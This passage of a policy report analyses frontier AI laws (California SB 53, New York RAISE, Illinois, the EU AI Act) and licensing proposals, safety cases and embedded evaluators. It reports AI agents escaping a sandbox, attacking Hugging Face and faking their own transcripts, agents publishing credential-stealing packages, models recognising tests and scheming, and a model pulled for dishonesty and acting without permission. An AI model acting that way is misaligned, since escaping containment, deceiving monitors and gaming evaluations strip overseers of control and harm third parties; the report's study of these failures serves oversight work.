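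| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; only the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | Nothing, unless the developer breaks its own framework or misleads people about the risk |
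| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents, plus a disclosure statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Private auditors, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in California, though an auditor reports whether the developer followed its framework |

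### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The three state laws define how large a catastrophe must be to count, but they set no limit on its probability. If a company estimates a 5% chance that its new model will help someone kill more than 50 people, SB 53 does not settle whether that risk is too high. The company must summarise its assessment in the transparency report, must not mislead people about the risk, and must follow its own framework. It may release the model if the framework allows release at 5%.

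If the framework forbids something the company wants to do, the company can change the framework. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Some companies would probably hold back because publishing the change could embarrass them, especially if journalists noticed. But the state could fine the company only for breaking its framework or failing to publish the change, not for choosing a bad framework.

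New York and Illinois have something like a licence, but neither state currently makes safety a condition of it. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to include the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. Illinois can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file. New York's office can require more information, so its version could become stricter without a new law.

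Smaller developers can escape even these penalties. A company that trains a frontier model and earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but the main penalty clauses of all three laws mention only large frontier developers. A start-up with no sales could therefore spend billions of dollars of investors' money building a superintelligence and owe no fine under those clauses for failing to report a critical incident.

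In the EU, too, the developer first judges what risk is acceptable, but the Commission can overrule it. However, the Commission's strongest powers concern keeping a model off the market. A company that trained a dangerous model and used it only on its own computers might be outside the Act altogether, which was a real problem in the summer of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran about 1,200 agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents got around both barriers. METR, which published a brief independent investigation in August, found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

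Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face and compromised part of its infrastructure. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents also faked their own transcripts, which people would use to check what the agents had done.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, also from August, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

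OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it did not intend to release. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, after the agents had started misbehaving but before they compromised Hugging Face.

These agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI could still shut them down once it knew what they were doing. But they were powerful models that had evaded OpenAI's controls, deceived the people watching them and attacked another company. A frontier AI law meant to cover anything short of a disaster should presumably cover what they did.

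### Whether California's law applied

SB 53 was in force and OpenAI is a large frontier developer, so it already needed a framework that covered internal use and models that get around oversight. It also had to publish a transparency report for GPT-5.6 Sol by 9 July, two days before the attack. It did not have to publish one for the internal model, because testing a model in-house does not count as "deploying" it.

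The harder part is whether OpenAI had to tell the state about the break-in afterwards. It had to if this was a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
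- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, or anything near $1 billion of damage, which rules out the first three kinds. The fourth fits better, because agents faked their transcripts. The fourth kind excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", but a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking, not their willingness to deceive it. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the deception had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and LawAI doubts that a developer can judge that with confidence.

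Developers also have to report incidents only if they involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and public information does not show whether the internal model meets that threshold. LawAI expects that more efficient training will soon produce models below the threshold that are more capable than today's best. A company could then have no duty to report incidents involving its model, even if the model were very dangerous.

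If the law did apply, OpenAI had until 4 August, 15 days after it discovered the incident, to report it. The report had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" describing it. SB 53 does not authorise the emergency office to order a technical investigation.

An earlier draft of the bill would have covered more. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, one of the changes that narrowed it was to count some kinds of incident only if they result in harm. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

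New York's and Illinois' laws had not taken effect in July. If they had, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but it would have been just as unclear whether it had to report at all, because both states copied California's four kinds of incident. The earlier text of New York's RAISE Act was broader. According to National Law Review, its reportable incidents included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which fairly describes what happened in OpenAI's sandbox.

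### Whether the European law applied

OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office, but LawAI's analysis shows that it might have had a decent legal argument for not doing so. Its disclosure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the European law is much better than the American ones.

The EU wrote most of its AI Act for AI *systems*, which are products with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose *models* after the release of ChatGPT but did not adapt the definition of a "serious incident". It still covers only death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

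Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and there is no public evidence of a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which in this part of the law seems to mean physical objects. The agents broke into computers without physically damaging them. Read literally, the Act therefore did not require a report.

The Commission reads it more broadly. Its guidelines count a serious cybersecurity breach "related to the model" as a serious incident, and the Code of Practice includes similar wording, with a five-day deadline. The guidelines do not make clear whether this covers attacks *by* a model as well as attacks *on* one. LawAI thinks it covers both, because one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, where the model clearly causes the breach. The purpose of the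 rule also supports this reading, since officials need to know about the danger to supervise dangerous models. However, neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts.

The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the internal model that did most of the damage. LawAI argues that the Act still covers the incident because of GPT-5.6 Sol, since a model can trigger the reporting duty even if it contributes only indirectly. Once that duty applied, OpenAI had to describe the whole incident, including the internal model's part in it.

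It is uncomfortable that European officials' claim to hear about the attack depended so much on Sol's involvement. If the internal model had acted alone, the attack would have been just as serious, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it did not have to tell them.

Ordinary criminal law might also apply. LawAI sees a plausible case under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a company can be guilty when its AI agents did something no employee intended. LawAI wants Congress to settle the question by making the law cover developers who recklessly let their agents break into other people's computers.

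### Whether any of these laws could have prevented it

A duty to report an incident cannot prevent that incident. These laws could have stopped the break-in only through the earlier duties, or through what officials and companies had learned from previous accidents.

The earlier duties were too general. SB 53 required OpenAI to describe how it managed the risk of models getting around oversight, but did not specify how strong a sandbox had to be. The EU Act required the company to reduce systemic risks and test its models against attacks. It even encouraged tests like this one, in which OpenAI had lowered its safeguards, because under the Code, developers should find out what a model can do at full strength. A Commission official with enough time and expertise might have spotted the weakness in the sandbox, but the Act did not require an official to inspect it before the test began.

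A more specific rule could have helped, such as one requiring developers to run hacking tests on computers with no physical connection to the internet, or to have people and software watch for unexpected traffic and stop the test when they see it. Developers could comply with either requirement today, because containing the agents did not require new science. It would have been hard for a legislature to choose the right rule in 2025, but a regulator with good engineers and the power to update its rules could do better. New York's new office has some of that power.

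Earlier reports might also have helped. In May 2026, two months before the break-in, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. If the company knew of it at the time, a prompt report could have led officials to ask how its agents were reaching the internet. It is unclear whether the answers would have led OpenAI to fix the sandbox by July.

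California may soon widen its law. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI has proposed that developers report certain events, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model or a model's escape from its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. Engineers can observe whether these events have happened, so a company would no longer have to assess catastrophic risk before deciding whether to report.

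LawAI also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. Developers would have to keep making reasonable efforts to detect incidents. At present the 15 days begin only when a company discovers what has happened, so a company that watches its agents less closely can report later. The state would also be able to compel testimony, examine the systems involved and warn other developers who might have the same weakness.

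With these changes, the law would work more like aviation accident investigation. Investigators might prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, though they could not have prevented that one. This approach depends on accidents being small enough to survive.

### Evidence on compliance so far

Most of these laws are too new to judge, and secrecy makes even SB 53 hard to judge. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. The state will publish a yearly summary of incidents from January 2027, but it will not name the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot normally find out whether a developer has reported an incident or whether the state acted on it.

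Incident reporting in Europe has a mixed record. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the RubyGems incident, and it has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that unclear law at least partly explains this record. It suggests rewarding companies that report, perhaps by protecting them from penalties, as aviation regulators do for some reports of mistakes. The Code already provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which helps, but company lawyers might want a firmer promise.

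By late August 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had, along with OpenAI, announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to a notice for an event on the subject (LawAI, 2026). Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, argued there that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate. The companies deserve some credit for going public, but nobody outside them knows how many other failures they haven't disclosed.

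Outsiders can at least read the published safety policies. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade developers on these policies and other safety practices. In its December 2025 index, the month before SB 53 took effect, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep very capable systems under control. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it may grade harshly, and the grades are too early to show whether the laws have improved anything. But a company with a D could publish the same plans under SB 53, follow them and comply fully with the law.

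## Requiring proof of safety before training or release

Under a licensing law, developers could not train or release a powerful model until a public authority had accepted their evidence that it was safe enough. California's SB 53 does not make good safety plans a condition of training or release. The two kinds of law differ most when nobody knows whether a model is safe, because SB 53 lets the developer go ahead while a licensing law makes it wait.

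### How a licence works

Drug approval in the United States is the usual model. In simplified form, it has five steps:

1. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a plan for testing it on people.
2. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the company tests the drug on people in stages, typically starting with a few dozen volunteers and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients.
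3. The company submits its evidence and asks for permission to sell the drug for a particular use.
4. The FDA's scientists check whether the evidence shows that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.
5. The FDA grants permission or refuses it. If it refuses, it explains what is missing, and the company can try again.

The FDA can judge a drug without knowing how to make a safe one or how the drug works. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that companies test on people never reach the market, and the agency can turn down a bad treatment for Alzheimer's disease without having a good one to suggest. It approved lithium for mania in 1970, though researchers still disagree about why it helps.

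So regulators can act before anybody solves alignment. They would need to recognise when a developer's evidence is inadequate, which is usually much easier than producing adequate evidence. If no developer ever produced adequate evidence, the licensing law would work as a ban, much like Yampolskiy's conditional pause.

But the FDA can approve a drug without knowing how it works only because it has an excellent test, the randomised trial. Researchers use chance to decide which patients get the drug and which get a dummy pill, then compare what happens to them. Without such a test of whether a developer can control a superintelligence, a regulator could still refuse every developer, but it could not reliably tell one that had solved the problem from one that mistakenly thought it had.

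The regulator would also need competent staff. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. She adds that reviewing models without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

### How close the American proposals come

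Several American proposals from 2026 would let officials stop a dangerous model, but some of the most detailed would require the government to show that the model is dangerous. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models, though it would override state AI laws.

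Anthropic says it wants inspections like those for aircraft. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company's June 2026 framework calls for independent tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. An agency could block models that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would apply to a company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research even if it had little revenue, unlike the main penalties in the state laws.

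The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress is weaker than this sounds. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The model would also have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. Suppose experts spend a year studying a new model and split evenly on whether it could escape human control. A drug regulator with evidence like that would refuse permission, but under Anthropic's draft the government would have to ask a judge to halt the model when half the experts believed it couldn't escape.

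Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed something closer to a licence. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, and that the government be able to block training or use if safeguards lag behind capabilities, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. A few hours later, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability, but it did not settle how anyone would enforce this.

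OpenAI would set these levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models. A regulator would therefore have trouble telling when a model had reached the level at which its developer needed permission.

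### What a test cannot show

A developer applying for a licence would probably rely heavily on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that the main weakness of these tests is that they can put a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper limit. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test has shown that ability, but one that fails may have been given poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and somebody else may get more out of it later.

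Part of the problem is statistical. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If researchers give a drug to 3,000 people and nobody's liver fails, the true rate of liver failure could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The FDA can accept this uncertainty because it can restrict or withdraw a drug that turns out to harm one patient in 2,000. But if a single failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone, a regulator might want the failure rate to be below one in a billion. The developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show that by testing alone.

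Even then, the calculation would hold only if the tests resembled the situations the system would face later. The most dangerous of these might be a chance to take over a country's power grid or weapons, and testers cannot safely give the system a real one.

Bad test results are much more informative than good ones. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company's reasons, as relayed by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, were that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would press ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. Tests can therefore keep a bad model off the market, although here the company applied them voluntarily and chose its own standard.

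### Models that recognise a test

Good results are even harder to trust because of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, which could let it behave well only when tested. A drug can't do this, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did. Their software recognised the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until it ended. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers began to uncover the deception by measuring the exhaust during ordinary driving.

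Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model could end up doing something similar without anyone intending it. This is because training rewards the behaviour that testers see, and the text of a test often contains clues that it is a test.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, measured how often models withheld or distorted relevant information during tests. Special training cut the rate for OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI cautioned in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could distort the result. If a regulator had required a rate below 1%, o3 would have passed, but nobody could have been sure how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

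Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that the best models of the time could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests during training and set limits beyond which training may not continue, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

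Testers can make their tests more realistic, or read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a test. They can also monitor how models behave in real use, much as researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Monitoring works well for minor misbehaviour, which people can survive and correct, but it would not help against a system that behaved perfectly until it had a chance to take control.

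### When the danger comes before the release

A new drug is fairly harmless in the lab, so a regulator can leave early research alone and step in before anyone takes the drug. An AI system can do harm before it is released. A regulator that examined only finished products would have had no authority over the internal model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

For superintelligence, developers would need permission before training, or at several points during it. But before training there is no model to test, so the developer could only forecast what the model would be able to do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot reliably provide such a forecast.

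One compromise is to train in stages. The developer would stop periodically to test the model and ask permission to continue, much as drug researchers start with a few volunteers and a low dose. This should work if a model that passes one inspection cannot become capable of escaping before the next. Nobody knows how much training is safe between inspections, and if inspectors allow too much, the model might escape before they can correct the mistake.

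Developers can also use a dangerous model internally, especially to build the next one. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help improve its successors, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. The delay would give people time to examine the model, though it would not by itself improve their tests.

OpenAI has begun to review its own models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its systems. This is a good test of whether the barriers hold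 against those models, but a superintelligence might find a way out that they missed.

### Safety cases

If no single test can prove that a model is safe, a regulator could ask for a *safety case*, which brings together many kinds of evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing AI as well as deploying it, so a developer would also have to explain why it was safe enough to train the model.

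A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this training run will not cause a catastrophe". The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence. For example, it might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, and cite the network's design and a record of failed attempts to break out. Reviewers can then look for the weakest step. They could accept every test result and still reject the case if the results do not support the conclusion.

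*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to argue that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The developer might show that the system is incapable of causing one, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. A superintelligence would almost certainly be capable of causing a catastrophe, and it might defeat any safeguard. Its developer would therefore probably have to show that it was aligned, which nobody yet knows how to do. The paper also discusses relying on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers, but this faces Yampolskiy's catch-22, because somebody has to establish that the advisers are trustworthy. A competent reviewer would currently have to reject any safety case for a superintelligence.

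On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

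The documentation would explain how the developer discourages misbehaviour, contains the model and monitors it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, and training should stop automatically if staff do not respond in time to an urgent alert. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would review each case. One staff member writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

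thezvi did not know whether all this would be enough, but thought that full implementation would be a huge improvement. It would still be much weaker than a licence, because the people with a veto all work for OpenAI. Drug companies also employ scientists who can stop a bad drug, and the FDA makes its own decision anyway. The September guidelines do not cover what happens to a model after training, either. OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, which covers the models regulated by California and the EU, applies its risk assessments to models that the company has released, but to internal ones only in some cases.

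### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator also needs a way to check whether the evidence in a safety case is true. One option is to have independent evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to do this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in the company's monitoring but did not verify that its repairs worked, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

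OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table draws on accounts of the terms in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it could help to establish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
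| METR | Whether OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produced misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed | The first phase covers one run, and METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough ground | It has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as it trains | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them |

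These assessors can see evidence that outside testers normally cannot, such as training data and records of a model's earlier behaviour. If OpenAI claimed that a model had never tried to get round its safeguards, Apollo might find a record of the model doing so. But finding no such record would not prove the claim, for the same reason that passing a test does not prove a model is safe.

The assessors also cannot be sure they have seen everything that matters. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that assessors may ask to speak to more people, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). thezvi adds that none of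 the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

thezvi also gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to choose any. Under a licensing law somebody would be. FDA inspectors can visit a drug factory, and a company that keeps them out risks losing its approval. Evaluators working for an AI regulator could have similar powers. The four assessors at OpenAI can report what they find, but these agreements do not let them stop a training run.

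### Tegmark and Ball on an "FDA for AI"

Max Tegmark and Dean Ball argued about licensing in late 2025 on Doom Debates, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, defended the institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The transcript appears in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

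Ball began by arguing that a ban would have to define superintelligence, and he expected any definition to cover useful and harmless systems, such as one that solved the great open problems in mathematics. Tegmark answered that the law would not need to mention superintelligence. It could list unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. A company that could not show this would have to wait until it could.

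Ball objected that regulators do not normally ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials check that a plane's turbine blades and thousands of other parts meet technical standards, rather than making the manufacturer prove that the plane will never crash. Nobody has such standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that companies could show that the risk was below a set limit, as nuclear reactor designers do when they calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

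Tegmark's answer addresses the objection that developers can't prove a negative, because a limit on risk doesn't require certainty. But it does not include a method for calculating the risk. Nuclear engineers can combine the failure rates of well-understood parts such as pumps and valves, but nobody can yet break down an AI system this way to work out how likely it is to escape control.

Ball also warned that early rules are hard to undo. He thinks the FDA's system, built around large trials that measure average effects, works poorly for treatments tailored to individual patients, and that the people who run those trials now have an interest in keeping it. An AI regulator could make the same kind of mistake. The compute thresholds in current laws may already be an example, if more efficient training makes them obsolete.

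Ball also worried that a regulator created to prevent an AI takeover might come under political pressure to block any model that threatened people's jobs. He said he would not be concerned about the outcome if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, although he would still oppose such a law. Tegmark offered to start with a single light requirement, a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government. That would meet Ball's objection as long as later legislators did not add more requirements.

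In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed supervising companies instead of approving each model, with rules that apply to a company because of features such as how much it spends on AI research. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages its risks without approving each loan. This approach has an advantage for superintelligence, because a supervisor could look at training and internal use, where the danger may first arise. Supervision need not replace licensing. Aviation regulators approve both the design of a plane and the company that builds it. An AI supervisor would also need the power to stop a training run.

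The two men differed most over whether society can safely learn from its mistakes. Ball said that in America, people usually start using a new technology, courts deal with the harm it does, and standards develop from experience. He expected standards for general AI models to develop over the next decade or longer. Tegmark agreed that this approach had worked for cars, but argued that it fails when even one mistake would be unacceptable, which is why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs and settle the lawsuits later. When Ball said that developers could already be sued for harm, Tegmark objected that nobody would be left to compensate if humans went extinct.

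Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case, and that extreme risks are a classic reason for other kinds of public policy. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* makes the same point about insurance and compensation funds, which also depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards.

Ball's best reply is that researchers may have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If so, a strict regulator could block the research a developer needs to qualify. An exception for approved researchers would give them a monopoly on an extremely powerful technology, which could lead to tyranny, the outcome Ball fears most. A staged licence would ease this problem by letting many companies do limited research under supervision, but only if the early stages were informative and safe.

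Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could legally launch a superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Even a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths, which could justify a light requirement aimed only at takeover. A heavy requirement would be harder to justify on that estimate, because around 60 million people die every year and a long delay to medical research could cause more deaths than the requirement prevented.

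Ball also suspected that no leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known what it did. Events in 2026 give each of them some support. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests went badly, but it had been slow to discover its own agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face.

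## How business and state interests shape AI rules

A licence to train frontier models would be very valuable to the companies that held one, because it would keep competitors out. Some critics think this is why leading AI companies ask for regulation. Others complain that the industry spends heavily to prevent it. A company could profit from either strategy at the public's expense, but the two would affect the law differently, so we can look for signs of each.

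### Why a company might want regulation

The usual starting point is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler pointed out that governments have the power to coerce, which even the richest company lacks. An industry might want the government to use that power to raise subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

The economist George Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have protection from competitors than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. When he wrote in 1971, the board that controlled American air routes had not let in a new major airline since 1938. Railways got similar help against lorries. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so could compete with the train.

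Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses so little. Stigler estimated that limits on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more, which was about $25 for each American. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but an oil company with millions at stake would hire a lobbyist.

An admiring anniversary essay in ProMarket on Stigler's article gives his line that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" as the main example of his overclaiming. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman. A rule can make people safer on balance and still favour large firms. Established drug companies can afford the Food and Drug Administration's required trials much more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close. Since drug approval is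 the usual model for licensing AI, a licensing law could both protect the public and entrench the leading developers.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory does not explain well why so many sincere people campaign for rules that enrich others. Bruce Yandle, another economist, worked on this question after joining a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators economics, but many already knew it, and some industry representatives feared he would get rid of costly rules.

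In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle used the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they made money when their legal competitors were closed.

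Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "crude". It does have a gap, because everybody in the story knows who the bootleggers are, while in real politics a company may sincerely fear a danger and also expect to profit from a rule against it.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that AI safety campaigners persuade lawmakers to focus on possible harms, and that established companies then shape the resulting rules in ways that raise their rivals' costs.

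### What capture would look like in AI

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. By this definition, a company that lobbies for a good law has not captured regulation, and neither has a company that benefits from a bad law it had nothing to do with.

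If large developers were using safety rules to protect themselves from competition, we should expect the rules to include fixed costs that small rivals cannot afford. If a licence application cost $20 million to prepare, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, but a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%.

The American state laws do not fit this prediction well, because their heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also pointed out that a company that can afford a billion-dollar training run can afford a $20 million application. Compliance costs would matter more if frontier training became much cheaper, or if lawmakers lowered the thresholds to cover universities and small open-source developers.

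Large developers might also ask for laws that require what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such a law would spare a large company extra spending on compliance while forcing its competitors to meet the same standard. California's SB 53 fits this prediction much better. Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a safety framework before the law required one, and the law lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. The law may still be good for the public, because companies can no longer quietly abandon their frameworks as they could when these were voluntary. But the leading developers gave up little by supporting it.

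Companies might accept a mild rule in exchange for protection from lawsuits or from stricter laws. An early version of SB 813, the California bill on private certification, would have given developers of certified AI a defence against some claims for injury and damage. A federal law that replaced state laws could also protect companies, but only if it were weaker than the laws it replaced. A strict federal licensing law would restrict companies more than the state laws did.

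### How a California bill lost its strongest parts

SB 53 is California state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. His first, SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, was much stricter, and some of its provisions do not appear in SB 53.

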